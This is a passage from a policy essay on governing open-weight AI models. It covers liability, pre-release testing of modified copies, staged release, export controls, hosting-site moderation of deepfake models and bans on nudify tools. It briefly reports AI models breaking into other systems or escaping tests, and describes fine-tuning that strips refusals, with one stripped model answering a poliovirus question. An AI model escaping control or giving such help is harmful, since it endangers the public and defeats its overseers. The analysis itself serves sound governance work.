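Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. It would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters, whose reporting Stan relays, named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

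The effect of a rule that covers only the "most capable" models depends on how legislators define the term. The best released models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so they will soon pass any fixed level of ability. But if legislators define coverage by comparison with the current leaders, a released model might never be covered, however dangerous it is.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Derek Slater (2026) makes the best general case against broad duties. He argues that obligations should match a developer's actual knowledge and control. His example is a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. The law made sense for Apple and Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts. Legislators responded by exempting systems whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify them.

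Copying that exemption into AI law would be a mistake, because a very large company could escape its duties by choosing a permissive licence. Slater's principle is sounder than the example. Like Buytaert's similar principle, it allows duties about training data and testing, but not a duty to monitor downloaded copies.

### Testing the version a modifier would make

Legislators could also require a developer to test its model after modifying it as a capable outsider would. The main justification is that such changes are foreseeable. Somebody will almost certainly remove the refusals from a popular language model, so the modified version is part of what the developer is releasing.

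Tse and colleagues call such testing a necessary step before an open-weight release. They want developers to try other changes besides fine-tuning, including editing the weights directly, merging the model with another, and training a second model on its output. They want auditors to have full access to the weights, because ordinary questions and answers show only the minimum harm a model could do. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, the tools the model can use, or the release plan changes materially.

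Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them would need standard tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This keeps costs down for developers of modest models. It also lets a series of modest increases through, so they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically and move the threshold if necessary.

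The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code addresses the difficulty of monitoring released models by concentrating on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

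A modifier becomes responsible under the European rules once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Under SB 1047, the test was how much the modifier spent. The two tests can lead to different results, because an hour of fine-tuning that removes every refusal costs almost nothing but might change the risk greatly.

The United States has a review programme that is voluntary, at least on paper. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it apparently leaves out models with open weights, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a trade association for small technology companies. He gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That plan would apparently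 exempt 1.2 from the review, even though publishing the weights cannot be undone.

Testing a model can be useful even when anybody can remove its safeguards, because the developer can test a copy from which it has already removed them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. This answers a common defence of the exclusion, which is that such testing is pointless. MacCarthy replies to the same defence that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning services or by training a copy on the models' answers. That is true but a weaker reply, since a host can notice the attempt and close the account.

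MacCarthy also mentions a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone. A regulator would also need to know whether the answer was correct and whether it gave a novice more help than a library would.

Testing is useful only if somebody can act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a government test before release. The testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the testing agency had enough staff to keep up.

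Letting a developer proceed when a review misses its deadline may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the company can still act on a result that arrives a week late. Once the weights are released, a late result is of little use. If the deadline passes, the default should therefore let the developer host the model but make it wait before publishing the weights. The regulator would also need a firm final date, or it could block any release by doing nothing.

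### Publishing in stages

Between refusing to publish and publishing everything on one day, there are several intermediate choices. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- A green model is one whose risk stays acceptable even after somebody has maliciously modified it, and the developer may publish the weights.
- A yellow model is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting sites. The developer might give the weights to vetted researchers, or run the model on its own service while it decides.
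- A red model has crossed a line set in advance, for instance on biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

The framework sets lower thresholds for open weights than for closed models, because a developer can keep controlling a dangerous ability in a model it hosts, but not after it publishes the weights. If a model turns out to belong in the red category after its weights are public, the framework offers little beyond help from others.

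Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, offers its own GLM-5.3 as the example. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This is decent evidence that a company competing at the frontier can delay publishing its weights, but weaker evidence that the delay made anyone safer, because the framework does not report the partners' findings or any change the company made as a result.

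The kind of trial matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 would discover a serious new misuse. A trial with 200 vetted partners would have about a 2 percent chance of including such a person, while a hosted trial with 50,000 ordinary users would have a chance of over 99 percent. Vetted partners are better at looking for dangers that somebody has already described. If the aim is to discover new misuses, as it would have been with Stable Diffusion, the developer has to give the public access while it can still withdraw it.

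Staged release relies on the premise that the developer has easy and effective options before release. The premise is strongest here because a delay requires no durable safeguard. The objection is that the public loses some benefit during the delay. University researchers and small firms wait longest, and the developer chooses who counts as vetted. A limit of a few months would answer most of this objection, though the purpose of staging is to make a model that fails its tests wait longer.

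### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants developers of the most advanced AI to pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful, as the law already requires of people who keep wild animals. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, is sympathetic to this proposal, especially where the main aim is to compensate victims.

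The hypothetical image model from the discussion of negligence shows how the incentives differ. People attempt to misuse it 10,000 times a year, and each success causes $5,000 of harm. A strictly liable developer without the filter owes $50 million. Adding the filter costs $1 million and reduces the liability to $20 million, for the 4,000 attempts it fails to block.

The filter thus saves the developer $30 million but prevents only $21 million of harm. The difference comes from the 1,800 blocked people who succeed with another tool, because another developer is then liable for the harm they do. Strict liability therefore gives a developer a reason to filter even where displacement makes filtering less useful to society.

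It also makes careful developers pay. A developer that installs the filter would owe nothing under a negligence rule, but it still owes $20 million under this one. If the model earns only $10 million, the developer will not release the weights, which is the outcome Ramakrishnan fears.

The reply is that few victims would recover anything in practice. If one in fifty could identify the model and win, the filter would save the developer $600,000, which is less than it costs. Strict liability for released models may therefore be too harsh where victims can prove which model hurt them and too weak where they can't. It also does little to serve the structural argument, which holds that developers should take precautions that work and gives no reason to charge them for harm they could not have prevented.

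Compulsory insurance would help where the damages exceed what the company is worth. The developer would have to buy cover before releasing a model, and an insurer might charge less for one trained on filtered data. American nuclear power stations have a similar scheme, in which each operator buys private insurance and all of them contribute if one accident exhausts it. A common fund for released models would let victims claim even if they could not identify the model involved.

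But an insurer needs a record of losses to set a price, and nobody knows how much harm any particular release has done. The risk also has no obvious end date, since downloaded copies can be used indefinitely. Until someone collects better figures, premiums would be mostly guesswork, and a cautious insurer would end up deciding which models the public may have.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

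Slabe proposes a new corporate crime modelled on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud.

In the version for AI, prosecutors would first have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and then that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Releasing it publicly would count as deployment. The company could escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe puts this burden on the company because it has the evidence. He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a firm that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

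This is the liability proposal closest to the structural argument, because the developer answers for its own precautions and not for somebody else's crime. However, Slabe designed it for AI agents that break into other companies' computers without being told to. The precautions he has in mind include those against "materially assisting" harm, but he does not discuss altered copies. A defendant would certainly argue that a model retrained by a stranger is no longer the system it developed. Legislators would have to settle that point, and they could reasonably hold the developer responsible for the crime if the modifier had only removed the model's refusals.

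A threshold of serious harm would also leave out most individual cases of fraud and fake nudes, unless the law allowed prosecutors to combine them. A jury would have to decide whether a developer had filtered enough of its data, and the verdict could give the developer a criminal record. A regulator with the power to order improvements seems a better first resort.

The idea has some political support. In September 2026, several senators from both parties pressed for both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their leading example was attacks by rogue agents, so released models were again not the main concern.

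### Published reports on safeguards

A reporting duty is much less demanding. The developer has to publish what it did to prevent misuse, and the public, customers and courts can draw their own conclusions.

Several American proposals would bind the original developer. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides on deployment, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made developers review their frameworks at least once a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

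*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to provide transparency and incident reports. The smaller image and video generators used to make most fake nudes would presumably fall well below that threshold.

Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a useful provision on marginal risk. It excludes from catastrophic risk any risk from information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). A developer could therefore excuse itself by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's model. This does much to stop developers from each using the others as an excuse.

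Publication by itself may not change much. It is hard to say how much Britain's Car Theft Index achieved, and people who use an unguarded image model may want exactly what the report warns about. Voluntary frameworks also have a poor record. *Beyond the Binary* found that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework.

The better argument for reports is that other duties depend on them. Ten developers of video models disclosed so little that researchers could not tell whether precautions reduced misuse. A good report would state how much data the developer removed, what the model could do after a harmful fine-tuning run, and how much that run cost. To address some developers' concern that this would help attackers, reports could give the results without the fine-tuning data or the recipe, as developers would when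 reporting a software flaw they had not yet fixed.

### Permission to release

The strictest duty would require developers to get government permission before releasing a model, or at least to give a government the chance to block the release. This is attractive for model weights because they cannot be recalled once released. It also needs the strongest justification, since a government would have to show that the model adds a serious danger and that no lesser precaution would be enough. If a similar model is already public, people blocked from using the new one could misuse that one instead.

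American proposals vary in how easily the government could block a model. The Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block models judged unsafe, but a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a higher bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) complains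 in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is.

For released models, the main difficulty is the word "imminent". The worst misuse may first require someone to download the model, gather data, retrain it and share the result. The danger might be large and quite likely but a year away, and by the time it was imminent, nobody could withdraw the weights. A test based on the probability and severity of harm over the model's useful life would fit better.

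The AI Kill Switch Act is another bill that could turn a sensible rule for hosted models into a ban on released ones. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models, and require them to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). No developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 had a similar requirement but limited it to copies under the developer's control. Without such a limit, a kill-switch law could ban open weights even though legislators never voted on that question.

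### Export controls

Governments can also apply export controls to models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts this episode and argues that such controls can still work for open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

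Kristian Stout is more sceptical. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he points out that officials can trace the bulky refrigerators that quantum computers need, whereas weights cost almost nothing to copy. Export controls have had mixed results even for physical goods. He cites a study of 2007 American controls on exports to China, which found that imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents.

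American law is also poorly suited to this purpose. Stout explains that export rules generally do not cover freely published software, and that putting a foreign company on a trade blacklist would not stop an American from downloading its model. A ban under emergency powers would face the exemption for informational materials that courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

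Stout would rather put duties on companies that provide access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. That is a good policy for hosted models, but it doesn't protect against someone who runs the weights at home. The original developer is the last party able to prevent that person's misuse in advance.

MacCarthy accepts that reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail, and he doubts that such a ban would be useless. Most people download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these. A banned model would survive on obscure websites, but ordinary companies would not look for it there. The evidence on pirate websites gives him some support, provided that the ban covers every comparable model. The ban would do very little to stop a state or a well-funded criminal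 group.

### Waiting for the first serious incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against restricting open weights now, even though he expects released models to become dangerous enough that governments ban them. He argues that the public resists making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly once the first small one has happened, so campaigners who demand a ban early will use up their political influence and lose.

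Alexander's argument depends on small disasters coming before large ones. He expects criminals to use released models to hack companies, costing them billions, and governments to act long before the internet collapses. He thinks biological attacks will follow the same order, with AI making an attacker twice as effective before it makes him a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two, and the government will panic. He also thinks people's ability to own their AI is worth preserving in the meantime, because it makes them less dependent on a few companies.

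He himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between the first stage and the last. If attempts happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of none is *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of attempts a year and *t* is the interval in years. The rates and intervals in this table are invented.

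| Attempts a year, on average | No warning in 6 months | No warning in 1 year | No warning in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| One | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Four | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would move the world towards the bottom row. But an attempt might fail unnoticed, or investigators might never learn that a model helped, and in either case it would not serve as a warning.

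Even if a warning incident does occur and the government bans open weights within a month, the ban stops only new releases. The model that caused the incident and every other model published before the ban remain available, and modifiers can go on improving them. Waiting for a warning is therefore safe only if society can live permanently with the most capable model released before the ban. That may well be true for hacking, where defenders can repair the flaws that attackers use, but it is much less clear for biology.

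Governments may also react to the wrong incidents. American legislators responded to the incidents of 2026, as Alexander would have predicted, but they talked most about those in which hosted models had escaped from tests.

His case is much stronger against a ban than against the milder options. He says people should feel free to support otherwise good policies that happen to burden open weights. Filtering an image model's training data or testing a modified copy wastes little if the feared disaster never happens.

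### Small developers and foreign laboratories

Every duty has some fixed cost, and fixed costs favour large companies. A testing programme that costs $2 million takes a tenth of a $20 million budget and a thousandth of a $2 billion one. Legislators usually respond by exempting developers below a threshold. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft of the Great American AI Act applied its framework duty to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

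Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of a released model, since its developer may be giving it away. It would be better to base requirements on a model's abilities, with lighter requirements for models much less capable than those already public. Governments could also pay for the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with only about five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

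Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has drafted a statute that treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the tuned version. The original developer would therefore not be responsible for versions that other people tune. Taken literally, though, the statute would give a student who adapts a model to Welsh the same legal status as the company that built it, so it needs thresholds even more than the other proposals do.

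Concentration of power is a more serious worry with permits than with precautions. Stout warns that a ban on open weights would give a few American firms a legally protected market. A filtering rule leaves the weights public, so competitors can still build on them. If officials must approve each release, large companies with good lawyers will win approval more easily, and a government could refuse a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

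The best released models mostly come from China, so an American duty that bound only American developers would give people an easy alternative and put careful companies at a disadvantage. It might even increase harm if users moved to a less guarded model. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of access to the American market for all models, including foreign ones, and using that condition as leverage in talks with Beijing. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft act would give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and a director who would oversee assessments of both foreign and American systems.

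Cooperation with foreign developers is possible. Z.AI delayed releasing its own weights and helped write a framework for others, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability though no American law required it to. But a foreign developer that earns nothing in the United States can ignore a condition on market access, while the American sites that distribute its weights cannot.

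## Policy options that bind modifiers, hosting sites and users

American hosting sites must obey American law wherever the developer trained the model, so a government might achieve more by regulating them than by regulating the developer. It could also act against modifiers, users, or the services that run altered models. Another option is to block the harm at a point that does not involve AI. Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control does not determine which option is best, since each party controls something different.

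The choice of whom to bind depends on how many parties a rule would cover, what they know about the misuse, whether they can stop it, and whether the law can reach them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight large hosting sites for image models advertised for purposes that at least one site restricts. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately, from 7,372 accounts. That definition is broad. More than a third of the models infringed intellectual property, for instance by copying cartoon characters, and only 935 imitated real people.

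| Party | How many | Knowledge of the misuse | Power to stop it | Reach of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | Thousands | High, if they built the model for abuse | Complete before publishing, little afterwards | Poor, since many are anonymous or abroad |
| Hosting sites | A handful of large ones | Low until they check or someone complains | High on their own servers, none over downloaded copies | Good for companies, poor for volunteer archives |
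| Services that run altered models | Many, often short-lived | High, since they receive every request | High | Mixed, though most need payments and a web address |
| Users | Unknown, but very many | Complete | Complete | One at a time, usually after the harm |
| Outside defenders, such as DNA suppliers | Few in some fields | Depends on the harm | High where the harm has to pass through them | Usually good |

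### Rules for modifiers

Williams and colleagues set out three ways for the EU and Britain to deal with risky modifications. One is to regulate modifiers directly by making them register, test the altered model and report incidents. A regulator could then intervene without relying on the original developer. But modifiers range from students to multinationals. Many could not afford the tests, and some would not realise that their fine-tuning had weakened a safeguard.

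Governments could instead make original developers guard against modification, which would keep the number of regulated companies small. However, the paper's list of measures includes vetting modifiers, monitoring their fine-tuning and revoking their access, and by its own account many of the measures would be impractical for open models. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent to do.

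Finally, governments could clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without passing new rules. That is quick and cheap, but guidance does not stop a modifier who wants to cause harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now. Once a government regulates original developers, they recommend that it also require those developers to consider likely modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only if officials find that modified models still cause enough harm to justify them. Even then, the duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to expect an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that new safeguards dealt with it.

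Requiring modifiers to register seems right for models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities. Like SB 1047, it would miss most fake nudes, because the image models behind them are usually too small to be covered. People who strip out refusals in order to commit crimes also won't register. Registration might still help hosting sites, which could refuse altered copies of a regulated model from anyone who hasn't registered.

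### The European one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a modifier who changes a general-purpose model significantly takes on the duties of a "provider", the Act's word for its developer. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the European Commission's guidelines assume that a change is significant if:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is a third of that, 2 × 10²⁴. A company that trains the model further with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations becomes the provider of the new version. A modifier who removes the model's refusals with 10²⁰ operations does not become the provider, because that is only one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how many operations the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic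 risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiment gives a more realistic comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on about 300 million. Computing rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.05 percent of the original computing. The rule's threshold is about 600 times higher.

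Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that few modifications are likely to reach the threshold for now, though the Commission expects more to do so later. The threshold works fairly well for finding companies that are building what amounts to a new model, but very poorly for finding people who make an existing model dangerous. It is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a change that used little compute had significantly increased systemic risk. The Commission would help modifiers and hosting sites by stating plainly in the guidelines whether removing all of a model's refusals counts as such a change.

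The one-third figure appears not to have changed in 2026, even though the EU amended other parts of the Act in July. But the Commission can now act on it. According to PYMNTS, enforcement of the duties on providers was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### CivitAI bans models of real people

CivitAI is the best-documented case of a hosting site trying to stop a particular misuse. Its earlier policy dealt mainly with what visitors could see, such as example images, and Hawkins and colleagues noted that it did not explicitly prohibit models of identifiable people made without their consent. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, were adapters for imitating real people.

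CivitAI changed its rules largely under pressure from companies that process card payments. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with content that depicts real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy the processor. From 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for the site's currency, which they spend on generating images, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. At about the same time the site banned models of real people altogether, citing both the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

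CivitAI gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they hid the copies under names like "Test model". A separate archive site directed visitors to the copy of a deleted model when they searched for its name, old link or hash (a short code computed from a file's contents).

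More than a week after that article, the models were still on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some, but not all, of them after the outlet sent it a list of links, and that it had not banned the most prolific uploaders by 24 July 2025. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. But a woman would struggle to find and report a model of herself if its page is called "Test model" and does not mention her.

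The policy itself may have been part of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's rules as prohibiting models of identifiable people without their consent, while 404 Media found no explicit ban. The rules clearly prohibited non-consensual sexual content, but an adapter that reproduces someone's face generates such content only when a user combines it with a sexual model or request. A site that wants to prevent this has to specify in its rules how it will treat such adapters.

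### How much of the misuse moved elsewhere

CivitAI deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that two University of Zurich researchers gave 404 Media. The outlet's reporter found a little over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, so about one in ten had visibly reappeared within two months. That doesn't mean the ban prevented nine-tenths of the misuse, because the archivists probably saved the most popular models first, many users kept their own copies, and anyone with a few photographs could train a replacement.

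In a later and wider sample, Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models listed in May 2026 on CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy. CivitAI had already removed 997 of them. They also report a "mass migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after CivitAI tightened its rules and a month before it banned models of real people. "Copying" would be a better word, because the number of new models of this kind on CivitAI barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, and an archive that imports hundreds of files in one day is probably using a program.

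There is also some evidence that the ban worked. Before it, CivitAI alone hosted nearly 34,000 adapters of real people. A year later, Wang and colleagues found 935 such models across all eight sites. The methods differ too much to treat this as a 97 percent fall, because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and would have missed models with names like "Test model". But people searching for a singer by name would miss those models too. The ban probably made these models considerably harder for casual users to find, and did much less to stop people who knew about the archive.

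Hugging Face could have done more with little effort. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories holding such files had no description or an empty one, which is a warning sign in a repository with hundreds of models. The site could also compare each new upload with a shared list of hashes of files other sites have banned, as the paper suggests. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, so a determined uploader can evade this check. But the archive uses hashes to help visitors find models, which gives archivists a reason to leave the files unaltered.

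Payment companies were effective because CivitAI needed their money, but they are poor regulators. Voters can't hold them accountable, and a site under their pressure may drop lawful adult content along with abusive models. They also have no influence over a free archive, though they may have more over modifiers who sell their work. Wang and colleagues found one network, linked to 668 models on three sites, that displayed 914 completed commissions for custom models.

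### When the hosting site also runs the model

Besides storing files, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small applications that visitors can use in a browser and that often run on the company's own servers. In Spaces, the company has most of the powers of a developer that hosts its own model, so the excuse that nobody can control downloaded copies does not apply.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most popular Spaces in June 2026. They used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video, and found that 3 percent checked the output and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed an AI-generated woman in response to a plain request.

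The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of the sexual ones, or about 650, were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7 percent) targeted a minor, and some of these are among the 650. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6 percent of requests, though some of the other people pictured may have been AI-generated.

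Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But it could be too high. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and people with sexual requests may be more persistent than people who want to remove a background. Even so, any site that runs image-editing tools for anonymous visitors can now foresee sexual use.

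Two days after the findings came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask how the company reviews Spaces and how a victim can complain (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked about the company's reported position that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would be technically impossible. A site can test applications without watching every request, though the company may be right that it can't filter or scan 1.5 million Spaces with different code. AI Forensics reports in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it built a prototype that runs such tests automatically. It would be sensible to require sites to test image-editing tools before listing them publicly, starting with the most popular ones.

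The same duty should apply to companies that sell access to other people's models, since they can close accounts and refuse payments. Wang and colleagues found that two commercial services had 3,930 entries for models in their sample, which customers could use without downloading anything.

### Whether licence terms survive

Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that a company serving a model through an API can enforce such terms by banning the user, provided it monitors what users do. The developer of a released model would have to find the user and sue.

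The terms also tend to disappear as people modify the model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face from October 2025 in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They started with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through fine-tuning, merging, compression and other changes. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved about every 1.31 modification steps. At that rate, roughly 59 percent would still display a restriction after one step and 20 percent after three.

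The paper also found that by the seventh step, only 9 percent of models had enough public information for an outsider to work out which restrictions applied. Restrictions lasted better in ordinary software. In a comparison group of software packages written in Python, licences became less strict over the first two steps and then levelled off, perhaps because a program lists the packages it depends on in a form that computers can read. A fine-tuned model automatically keeps its parent's abilities, but its maker has to copy over the licence.

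In simulations by Xu and colleagues, making each model on Hugging Face inherit its parent's terms did not move the seven-step limit until the site enforced the rule for more than half of the pages with missing information. Many families of models have no stated licence anywhere in their ancestry, so there is nothing to inherit. Requiring every page to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. At 75 percent enforcement, the limit rose to about 20 steps on average, though the range was very wide.

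These results concern whether people can see a restriction. It may still bind a modifier who has deleted it from the page, but someone who downloads the fifth version in good faith may never learn of it. The terms disappear even more often in the step from a model to an application, where *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI survived only 4.2 percent of the time. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes standard open-source licences as fundamentally incompatible with restrictions on use.

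Licence terms are still worth having because they cost almost nothing and give hosting sites grounds for removing a model and honest companies a reason to avoid certain uses. But a blackmailer will ignore them, so courts and regulators should give them very little weight when judging whether a developer took precautions.

### Offences for tools built for abuse

Legislators can avoid most of the difficulty over general-purpose models by prohibiting tools made for abuse. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, includes an offence for AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. The offence covers the modifier and anyone who keeps or passes on the altered model, and police can act before they have identified a victim. It does not cover the developer of a general image model, who optimised it for something else. Prosecutors will find the purpose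 easy to prove when the training pictures or the advertising reveal it, and harder when a modifier claims to have built a tool for adult pornography.

The EU has gone further with "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 added a ban to the AI Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the ban has applied since 2 December. Its wording, quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

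General-purpose tools can fall under the ban too. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such images, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. This requirement suits a service like Grok, but it is less clear how it applies to a developer that publishes only weights, because the AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, not a system in itself. An adapter on a download page may not count as a system either, though a Space that undresses people plainly does. A person running the model at home can also leave out the safeguards Kitson mentions.

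Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still available in the EU one day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But many such sites can move to a new address in hours, so regulators will probably have to work through payment companies, app stores, search engines and internet providers. Britain's experience with pirate sites suggests blocking many nudify sites at once.

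The American TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with the images instead of the tools. Since May 2025 it has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, which could cover an example picture on a model's download page but apparently not the model. The duty also starts only after publication, when a whole school may already have seen the picture.

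### Blocking the harm outside the model

Some harms require a step that does not involve AI. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs its genetic material, and laboratories often buy DNA from companies that assemble it to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones, check who the customer is, and refuse. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a new model, an old one or a textbook, and the customer cannot disable it by fine-tuning a model.

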